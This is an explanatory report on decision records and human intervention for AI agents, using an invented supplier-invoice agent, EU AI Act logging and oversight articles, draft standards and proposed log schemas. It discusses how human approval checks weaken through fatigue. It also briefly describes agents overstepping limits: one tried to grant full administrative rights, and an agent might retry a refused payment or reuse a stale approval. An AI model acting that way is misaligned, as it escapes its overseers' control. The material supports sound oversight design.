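# Standard decision records and human intervention procedures for AI agents

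## Agents, decision records and human intervention

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, with little human input between the steps. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as searching a database, sending an email or ordering a payment. Software engineering is the largest use so far. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its models, attributed nearly half of all tool calls to software engineering and no more than a few per cent each to customer service, sales and finance.

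People who delegate work to an agent need to be able to find out what it did and change what it does. A decision record is a structured entry that shows what an agent, or a person overseeing it, decided, on what basis, under whose authority and with what result. An intervention is a human act that changes what an agent does: approving, refusing, editing, pausing, stopping, reversing or withdrawing access. An intervention procedure is a written rule that sets out when to call in a person, whom to call, what they may do, by when, and what happens if they do not answer.

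In an invented example, a firm's agent handles 400 supplier invoices a day, in about 25 steps each. The agent pays invoices of up to €5,000 without approval. Larger payments, about 20 a day, go to a named approver, and if the approver does not respond within 30 minutes, the firm does not pay. One of the 20 is for an €18,400 invoice from a supplier whose bank details changed the day before. The supplier may really have switched banks, but fraudsters also write to accounts departments posing as suppliers who have, so this invoice deserves a closer look than most.

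### One task, step by step

The model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and can block them. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the resulting loop, and InfoQ's trade-press summary *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes much the same loop in OpenAI's coding agent.

To process the invoice, the harness sends the model the firm's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the invoice. The model responds with a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. The first request is to look up the purchase order. The harness runs the tool call, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The next request is for the supplier's bank details. This loop continues until the model produces an answer with no tool call, which ends the task. GitHub's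 *The agent loop*, which documents another coding agent, describes each pass through the loop as exactly one model call, with the full history sent every time. Below, a "step" means one such pass and any tool calls it produces.

The most important point for control is between the request for a tool call and its execution. A firm can place a hook there, which is its own code that runs before the call. Anthropic's hooks can return one of four answers (allow, deny, ask or defer), attach a reason, and rewrite the call's arguments. "Ask" brings in a person, while "defer" ends the run at that point so that the firm can resume the call later, which suits an approver who has half an hour to reply.

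| Point in the loop | In the invoice case | What a record can capture | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | The invoice arrives | The instructions and the agent's limits | Set the €5,000 limit, withhold a tool |
| After a model call | The model requests the supplier's bank details | The request, and any reasoning the model printed | Correct or redirect the agent |
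| Before a tool call runs | The model requests a payment of €18,400 | The arguments, the rule that applied, the approver's answer | Approve, refuse or edit |
| After a tool call | The bank's system confirms the payment | The result | Pause or stop the remaining steps |
| After the task | The agent closes the file | The whole sequence | Try to reverse the payment, tighten the limits |

Recording at each of these points is technically easy, but what people record is uneven. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed an action. Inputs and outputs pass through the harness anyway, whereas someone has to deliberately attach the permission to the action. A typical log would show that the agent sent €18,400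 to a certain account, but not what entitled it to do so.

### What counts as a decision

Handling the invoice takes 25 steps, and most of them only fetch something. Calling each one a decision would make it hard to find the few that commit the firm to anything. Existing vocabulary is little help because the meaning of "turn" varies, even within one company. In Anthropic's developer documentation, a turn is one pass through the loop, but in its usage research, a turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls.

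The choice affects any number a firm reports. Suppose people overrule the invoice agent four times a day. With the same agent and the same people, the override rate is 1% if each invoice counts as a decision, but 0.04% if each step does.

It also determines which errors a person can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one call, while someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announces an automated check that replaces most permission prompts in the company's coding agent, gives a real example of a wrong detail. An employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, which was a sound plan, but in one call the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control.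 Likewise, the invented firm wants the agent to "match the invoice to the order, then pay the supplier", but the account number in the payment call could be wrong.

A less obvious defect of keeping one record per tool call is that skipped checks go unrecorded. An agent that never checks whether the bank details are new makes no call for that check, so it leaves no record of the mistake.

People seem to treat large and small units differently. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that users read the plans, but it is far from proof that they judge plans better than prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, and a user may reject a plan because they want the work done another way.

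A usable unit lies somewhere between the call and the task. The World Economic Forum, in World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, builds its checkpoints around "consequential events", outputs with significant legal, financial, security or similar effects. That is a sensible core. For records it needs one addition: the points at which an agent accepts something as true, or skips a check, and a later commitment depends on it. The €18,400 invoice then contains about five decisions:

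- the agent accepts that the invoice matches the order;
- it accepts the new bank details as the supplier's;
- it sends the payment to the approver because the amount exceeds its limit;
- the approver answers, or does not;
- the agent orders the payment, or closes the file unpaid.

The remaining steps stay in the trace, the linked record of the whole task. Each step is a span that an investigator can open when a decision looks wrong. A firm chooses which steps get a decision record by judging what someone will later want to ask, and a different firm could reasonably choose differently, provided it writes down its choice.

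### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

Four hundred invoices at 25 steps each make 10,000 steps a day. At half a minute per step, reading them takes about 83 hours, the full working day of more than ten people, so the firm might as well process the invoices by hand. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that oversight can take so many resources that it cancels the benefit of delegating. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats approval of every action as impossible once agents run long chains of actions. People therefore have to choose where to focus their attention, which can be before an action, during the run or after it.

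**Approving** means the agent stops and waits for an answer. It is the only human check that can keep a particular wrong payment from leaving the bank, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, partway through each, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which probably made them less vigilant. An accounts approver whose name is on the payment should do better, but *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

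Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that the check did not block the other 11%. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

An action awaiting approval need not stop an agent's other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software hold only the actions that depend on it, let the rest continue, and check the held actions against current information before they run. With one invoice held, the other 399 go ahead. If the supplier's details change again before approval, the agent has to check the held invoice against the new details.

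**Watching** means that the agent proceeds and a person interrupts when something seems wrong. Experienced users tend to rely on it more. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which may be right. But people most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so the figures are clearer evidence of people steering the agent than of people catching danger. Watching also requires an action slow enough to interrupt, which a payment order sent in a single call is not.

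**Reviewing afterwards** gives reviewers time to compare whole tasks, so they can notice patterns that no single approval would reveal. It only works as a safeguard if someone can undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, but one of its own models classified them, and the sample was weighted heavily towards software, where actions are routinely undone. Money sent to a fraudster's account is much harder to recover. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification rather than control when an agent asks a human only after taking an irreversible step.

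In practice, people combine these methods and set limits in advance. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Besides monitoring the agent and reviewing its work later, the developers restricted it before it started and made plans with it. The invented firm's €5,000 limit is one such restriction. It sends 20 payments a day to a person, which at five minutes each takes an hour and forty minutes instead of 83 hours. But someone who learns of the limit can avoid approval by sending invoices for €4,900, so a reviewer should also read a sample of the 380 payments that nobody approved. Reading 20 complete traces, or 500 steps, takes a little over four hours.

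### Why the record and the intervention need each other

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring plus intervening. In their account, the capacity to intervene requires enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. They add that monitoring suffers when the relevant information is hidden, late or scattered across systems.

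An approver who receives only the question "Pay €18,400 to this supplier?" and two buttons can control the payment without understanding it. The supplier is familiar and the amount is plausible, so they press yes. If the message has the same buttons but also includes two facts from the record, that the account number is a day old and that the agent accepted it on the strength of an email, the approver has a reason to telephone the supplier on the old phone number.

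The dependence also runs the other way. Suppose the firm did pay and nobody recorded the intervention. An investigator cannot tell whether the approver said yes, whether 30 minutes passed and the agent paid anyway, or whether the request never arrived. A lack of response needs its own entry because it has an effect under the firm's rule. The scope of a refusal needs an entry too. *Let the Agent Do It?* calls for tools that let people distinguish denying one action from ruling out a whole approach. An agent that mistakes a ban on the new account for a refusal of one payment may try again the next day.

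Approvers have their own interest in what the decision record shows. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis that warns of the human overseer becoming a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. An entry that shows what the approver saw and how long they had is their best defence, though the firm could also use it as evidence that they did not look. Products have begun to combine decision records with human intervention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that tools from OpenAI, Amazon and LangChain, a maker of agent software, converge on a design in which the agent pauses, presents structured information to a person and resumes only on an "explicit, recorded decision".

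### What a common standard would add

A careful firm could do all of this alone, with its own field names and its own definition of an approval, but those choices cause problems when someone outside the firm has to read the records.

The simplest reason for a shared standard is comparison. The overruling rates of 1% and 0.04% came from the same agent on the same day, but without a shared unit, a buyer choosing between two agents or an insurer pricing cover for them could not know that. A World Economic Forum paper argues for shared definitions so that an organisation's technical, operational and governance staff assess deployments by the same parameters. The argument is stronger for separate organisations, because they cannot resolve differences in definitions at an internal meeting.

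Exchange is harder because the supplier may also have an agent, and that agent may be the one that confirms the new bank details. The World Economic Forum playbook describes a buyer's agent and a vendor's agent working under different authority limits or approval rules. It offers no method for resolving the conflict, but concludes that firms need a standard way to define and verify what an agent may do. For the €18,400, the firm would want its own software to be able to check whether a person at the supplier authorised the confirmation.

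The EU AI Act already requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Auditors and regulators have to read records from many firms whose systems they did not build. With a common format, an auditor could run the same checks on every firm without first learning each one's terminology.

A shared format would not be enough, because records with the same structure may not mean the same thing, as Wang and colleagues caution. Two firms may both fill in an "approved by" field, but one might name a person who opened the invoice and the other a department head whose automatic rule let it through. A standard therefore has to define what an approval is before anyone can count approvals across firms.

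## Finding out which laws and standards apply

The EU AI Act is the only text on agents' records and human oversight that regulators can enforce with fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of a firm's worldwide turnover. The others are standards, drafts and official advice, which firms follow by choice or because a customer insists. The Act's logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, so a firm first has to work out whether its agent is one.

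### Why the invoice agent probably escapes

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, as many medical devices do. Or it may be intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams or border control.

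Paying suppliers is not among those uses, so the duties probably do not apply to the invoice agent, even though it works alone for most of the day and moves money. They do apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, even if it can only read CVs and produce a list. The classification depends on the harm that a use can do to people's health, safety or rights, not on whether the system is an agent.

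Adding a human approver does not change the high-risk classification either. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a recruitment tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, and an agent probably cannot rank applicants without profiling them. Splitting the work among several agents is unlikely to help. The law firm Arthur Cox says the Commission's draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent extracts facts from CVs, another scores them and a third sends the rejections, the hiring company should expect a regulator to treat the three together.

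These readings are provisional. According to the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July, lists "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies. The code describes which kinds of system an assessment body is competent to assess, and does not make any agent high-risk.

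The invented firm could still bring its invoice agent within the duties by changing what the agent is for. Annex III covers rating the creditworthiness of individuals, so having the agent score suppliers who are sole traders would be risky. It also covers monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. The firm could start doing this without realizing that Annex III applies, because the approval records show how quickly each approver answers and how often each one refuses, and someone will eventually want the agent to rank the approvers.

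The firm must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, because this duty covers providers and deployers of any AI system. Under the Omnibus wording, it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training the approvers on the mistakes the agent makes would be an obvious way to comply. Bookkeeping, tax and data-protection law also apply to the firm's payments, whether a person or the agent makes them.

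### Who counts as the provider

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The distinction is clear for off-the-shelf software, but many firms assemble an agent themselves from a purchased model, a harness and their own tools. The Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service, so a firm that builds its own screening agent is both provider and deployer and has to meet both sets of duties.

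A firm that buys a finished agent can still become the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, this happens if it uses a general office agent to rank job applicants. The Omnibus then requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will presumably include this restriction in their terms, so it is worth checking for it before the personnel department tries out the agent.

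### Article 12: what the system must be able to log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events over their whole lifetime (*Article 12*, unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The events must be relevant to three purposes, each of which can be illustrated with a screening agent.

The first purpose of the logs is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. A sudden run of rejections among older applicants would be a sign of risk. A substantial modification is a change the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and which affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, such as a new tool that lets the agent reject people without asking anyone. Logs must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it, for instance by comparing error rates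 across customers, and help the deployer monitor it in daily use.

Article 12 does not say which fields a log needs, with one exception. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
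- the identity of the people who verified the result.

A provider of any other high-risk system has to infer the log's contents from its purposes, so the log may record too little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual contents (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors) are not enough for conformity where people and AI systems work together. It says that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody actually exercised, and that such a log would not reveal them.

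This is persuasive as a description of what goes wrong, but more doubtful as a reading of the law. The legislators required the names of human reviewers for biometric identification, and a court could infer that they chose not to require them elsewhere. The best reply is that a deployer can hardly monitor a screening agent without knowing when recruiters overruled it, so the general purposes already call for a record of that. A court need not accept either argument, and a provider can avoid this uncertainty by logging its customers' interventions.

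### Article 14: what overseers must be able to do

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures have to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, which is the one place where an agent's independence does count. A provider can build the measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

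- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In the screening case, a recruiter needs to know that the agent reads foreign qualifications badly, to see why it placed someone 212th, and to be able to move that person up. A button marked "confirm ranking" would do very little to meet these needs. In Anthropic's experiment with coding sessions, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. This suggests that the item on automation bias will be the hardest to satisfy, because people don't become aware of their own inattention by reading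 a warning about it.

Halting an agent between two steps may not leave it in a "safe state". Suppose a recruiter stops the screening agent after it has emailed rejections to 140 of 300 applicants. The firm has then treated applicants differently only because of their place in the queue. A better stop function would hold all the emails until the batch is complete, or at least list the ones already sent.

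Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. It sets no deadline for an overseer to respond and no rule for what happens if nobody does, so the invoice firm's rule that 30 minutes of silence means no payment is more specific than the article. Article 14 prescribes a particular check only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

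### Articles 19 and 26: who keeps the logs and who watches

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

Each party's duty covers only the logs under its control, and different parties often hold different parts of an agent's record. If the supplier of the screening agent runs the harness on its own servers, the supplier holds the model calls and tool calls, while the employer's personnel system holds the recruiter's corrections. Both parties could comply with the law even though neither could reconstruct a rejection alone. An employer that wants the full record has to negotiate a contract that gives it access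 to the supplier's logs, including after the contract ends.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An assistant who can only forward complaints to the supplier lacks the necessary authority, however well trained. The deployer must monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the use. Separate rules cover how to report serious incidents.

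National authorities will supervise most deployers. When one company or group supplies both an agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Omnibus generally makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising that agent. The AI Office can order the operator to explain the system and to keep any data and documents the Office needs for an investigation. National authorities still supervise firms in other groups that only use such an agent.

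### When the duties begin

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons: standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, so the work a provider did to comply with them by 2026 still counts.

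If a provider lawfully puts a screening agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties do not apply to it, or to further copies of the same type and model, until the design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Agents are poor candidates for this exemption because their suppliers keep changing them. Letting a screening agent send rejections is almost certainly a significant change. Replacing the underlying model with a newer version is harder to classify, because the agent's purpose stays the same but it may rank the same 300 people in a different order. A firm that relies on the grace period should keep a dated list of such changes, since it may have to show that none was significant.

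### The standards that are meant to fill in the detail

Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act set aims but don't specify how to engineer a system that meets them. Standards are supposed to supply that detail. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Draft standards don't carry this presumption. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

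Four texts are relevant, two on logging and two on oversight. In each pair, one is from the international bodies ISO and IEC and the other from their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how the logging pair fits together. Under a 1991 cooperation agreement, ISO takes the lead where experts already agree on the technical approach. The European standard then refers to the international one and adds an annex that maps its own clauses to the AI Act. The presumption of conformity comes from this annex, so a firm that follows only the international text would not have it.

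**ISO/IEC 24970, on logging,** is the furthest along. An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists a voting period from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith reported that the text had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, already uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but labels the European version "FprEN", the prefix for a final draft. The designation suggests publication in 2026 but doesn't prove that the standard has been published, so anyone citing it in a contract should check ISO's catalogue that day.

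According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the 2025 draft requires logging during routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators. The intervention logs could provide evidence of human oversight. Logs should also include details of errors and how the system handled them, including retries, escalation and recovery. The draft provides a sample data structure but no fixed schema, so following it would not by itself give auditors a common format.

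prEN 18229-1, the European draft on logging, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) warns on its cover that the text may change without notice and that nobody may call it a European Standard. EN 18229 does not yet exist as a standard, so a supplier that advertises its agent as certified to it is making a false claim.

Its contents page shows no general list of required fields. Clause 5.3 covers how to identify the events to log, with a subclause on continually reassessing them. Clause 5.5 sorts events by the purposes in Article 12, in nearly the same order: hazardous situations, potential substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and support for the deployer's own monitoring. The introduction describes this part as setting requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged". Only the clause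 on remote biometric identification has headings for specific log contents, and they match the four items in the Act.

The draft refers to a companion text on risk management, prEN 18228, and providers would apparently identify hazards first, then log the events that could reveal them. For the screening agent, one hazard is that it marks down people who took parental leave. The provider might therefore log every score that fell because of a gap in employment, and every such score that a recruiter reversed. If the provider later lets the agent search applicants' social media, this creates new hazards, and the provider must review the list of events. This approach suits agents better than a fixed list would, because their tools vary so much, but the quality of the log depends on how well the provider anticipated failures.

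**prEN 18229-3, the European draft on human oversight,** is the newest of the four. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists its publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the German comment period as 7 October 2026. According to StandICT.eu's database entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will contain requirements and guidance for any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A firm that only uses an agent is therefore a secondary audience. The standards bodies must still address comments on both European drafts before publishing final texts, and the Commission must cite those texts before they carry any presumption of conformity.

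**ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight,** is guidance, as its full title states, so a firm could learn from it but would find little to certify against. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a November 2025 draft whose comment period ended on 16 February 2026. This draft is older than the European oversight draft, but the listing does not show when it will be final.

Standards also cost money to read, unlike laws. DIN sells the European oversight draft from €105.20 and the international one from €74.40.

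### Official advice and private proposals

The texts described so far are of little use to the invoice firm, whose agent is probably not high-risk. Two government efforts address AI agents specifically, whatever they are used for, but neither is binding.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. It has three strands: meetings and studies that lead to voluntary guidelines for industry standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research into how agents prove their identity and how to evaluate their security. NIST also asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. The identity work is probably the most useful part for the invoice firm, which may have to deal with suppliers' agents as well as its own.

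NIST describes the initiative as offering voluntary guidelines and leaving the standards to industry. That description does not support the claim, in a law-firm article on Mondaq, that the initiative turns agent risk into "a regulatory compliance obligation". The article also describes a more plausible, indirect route to legal effect, in which customers write NIST guidance into contracts and claimants' lawyers cite it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. That could happen only if the guidance is detailed enough for a court to apply.

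The other effort is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a guide that six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published together. The US National Security Agency announced it as a cybersecurity information sheet on 30 April (NSA, 2026), and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed on 1 May (CISA, 2026). According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guide is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate such systems, so its intended readers include the invoice firm.

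The guide treats reduced accountability as one of the main risks, alongside weaknesses that agents inherit from language models and the extra openings their tools give attackers. According to A&O Shearman's summary, it recommends building in security controls from the start and beginning with lower-risk tasks. The invoice firm could let its agent match invoices to orders for some months before allowing it to pay any, and use the records from those months to decide whether €5,000 is a sensible limit.

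Finally, a firm looking for a ready-made record format will come across Internet-Drafts, which are working documents posted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may post one, although the name and layout make them look official. Each draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, and most never become standards. A draft can still contain excellent ideas about agent records, which a firm is free to use, but a supplier's claim that its product "conforms to an IETF draft" is not evidence that anyone at the IETF has approved the design.

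### The texts side by side

| Text | What it asks for | Of whom | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Ability to log events automatically for three purposes; minimum contents only for remote biometric identification | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding law, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Providers, with some measures for deployers to carry out | Binding law, not yet applicable | As for Article 12 |
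| AI Act, Article 19 | Keeping the logs under one's control, for at least six months as a rule | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding law, not yet applicable | As for Article 12 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers with authority; monitoring; keeping logs as under Article 19 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Binding law, not yet applicable | As for Article 12 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging capabilities and a sample information model | Mainly providers | Voluntary; final draft | Final-draft stage by 5 June 2026 |
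| prEN 18229-1 | A method for identifying which events to log | Mainly providers | Voluntary; draft, no presumption of conformity | Sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Requirements and guidance for human oversight | Mainly providers | Voluntary; draft, no presumption of conformity | German comment period ends 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Organisations that want advice on oversight | Voluntary; draft | Comment period ended 16 February 2026 |
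| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing compulsory; work on guidelines, protocols and agent identity | Industry and researchers | Voluntary programme | Launched February 2026 |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Security controls from the start; lower-risk tasks first | Those who design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Official advice, not binding | 30 April and 1 May 2026 |
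| Internet-Drafts | Whatever their authors propose | Anyone who chooses to use them | No standing as standards | Each expires after six months |

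## Choosing the fields of a decision record

The invoice firm has to choose which fields to record, because no law or finished standard specifies them. A good starting point is the questions people will ask about a payment afterwards. Who ordered it, and for whom? What permitted it, and what information was it based on? Which model and settings was the agent using? What did the agent or the approver decide, what happened next, and can anyone still undo it? The firm has to choose the fields in advance because some of the answers are available only briefly. For example, the supplier database holds only current bank details, so it may not show the ones the agent read last month.

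### Published lists of fields

The most detailed list comes from Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an Internet-Draft that reached version 01 in August. Each record is a JSON object, which is a piece of text that pairs field names with values. Twelve fields are mandatory:

- identifiers for the record, the session and the previous record;
- the time;
- the agent and its software version;
- the type of action, its details and its outcome;
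- a trust level, which grades how firmly anyone has verified the agent's identity;
- a hash of the previous record, a kind of fingerprint that exposes later changes;
- whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

Another 15 fields are optional, including the model, the reasons for a refusal and any human override. The field list is useful, but Sharif's tables matching it to laws and standards are unreliable. They present the AI Act's minimum log contents for remote biometric identification as general requirements, and they describe ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on life-cycle processes.

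Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, first searched four databases of research literature for a suitable existing format. He found more than 25 formats with a published, machine-readable definition of their fields. He compared them against four layers of information usually stored in separate systems: what a model produced, which rules applied, how the systems involved depended on each other, and governance information such as human overrides. No format covered all four. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against written rules. The log records the rule, the input and the result, but has no fields for the model or for a human override.

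Solozobov's own format, the Decision Event Schema, covers all four layers, but he chose the layers and then designed the format around them. He has not yet measured its performance and estimates it from other systems' benchmarks. Still, the search supports the more modest conclusion that a firm is unlikely to find one existing format that answers all its questions.

The schema has ten required fields: its own version number, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic used, the output, whether a human overrode the decision, the time, a sequence number, a hash entry, and a label for how complete the record is. A record with only these fields could show that the decision was "pay" and that nobody overrode it, without naming the model, the agent or the rule.

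A second Internet-Draft from August, *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026; the draft gives the surname only as "B"), instead sets out what a record must be able to prove and leaves the field names to others.

The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, lists 191 testable requirements. Version 1.0 covers agents in chapter 9 and logging in chapter 12, so a firm deciding how to log approvals should read both. An unofficial Japanese translation of an earlier version, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, includes a logging requirement at level 1, which applies to every AI system. The suggested fields include the time, user, session, model version, a hash of the input, the version of the standing instructions, a confidence score and safety filter decisions. By default, the log should leave out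 the text of prompts and responses.

Logging was chapter 13 in that version, so a contract that cites an OWASP requirement should give the version as well as the number. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also took over the Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcing limits while an agent runs.

| Question | Sharif | Solozobov | B | OWASP logging list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
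| Who acted? | Agent and version, mandatory | Only in fuller records | Whoever signs the record | Session |
| For whom? | No field | No field | No field | User |
| With what permission? | Optional reference to a rule | Rule and version, in fuller records | The authorisation decision itself | Safety filter decisions |
| On what inputs? | Optional hash | Each input with its source and version, in fuller records | Left open | Hash |
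| Which model and settings? | Model optional; settings recommended at the start of a session | Both, in fuller records | Left open | Model and instruction versions |
| What was the decision? | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory for permissions and refusals | Safety filter decisions only |
| What resulted? | A second record after the action | A linked record added later | A record on entering each new state | Not listed |
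| Can anyone undo it? | No field | No field | No field | Not listed |
| What did a person do? | Optional override details | Whether an override occurred; details if one did | Left open | Not listed |

If the invoice firm adopted any one of these unchanged and the €18,400 went to a fraudster, the record would not show whether the firm could get the money back, which is the first thing it would ask.

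### Recording actions or recording authorisations

Most software writes a log entry only when something happens, so the log leaves no trace of actions that someone prevented or that never happened. Suppose that on one day the firm's approver receives 20 payment requests. She approves 15, refuses three and misses the deadline on two. One of the 15 approved payments then fails because the connection to the bank breaks. A log of completed payments would show only 14 of the 20, and a reader couldn't tell from it which of the other six were refused, missed the deadline or failed because of the broken connection.

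B's solution is to record the authorisation decision, which exists whether or not an action follows. All 20 requests then leave a record, and the six missing payments become informative:

- **Refusals** show what the agent tried to do. Three attempts to pay the same new account may be the first sign of fraud. B claims that refusals are the records people most often need and least often keep, which is plausible, although the draft gives no figures.
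- **Expired requests** explain why a supplier went unpaid, and reveal whether the deadline is too short for the people who have to meet it.
- **Approvals that nobody used** can be dangerous. If the approval for the failed payment remains valid, the agent could use it next week, after someone has changed the bank details again.

An authorisation record does not show that any money moved, so the firm also needs a record of the result. For high-risk systems, Sharif's draft requires the software to write one record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the system, and another afterwards that refers back to the first. The first version had no such rule, and Sharif acknowledges that a log could have conformed fully to it without containing any evidence that a check had ever stopped an action.

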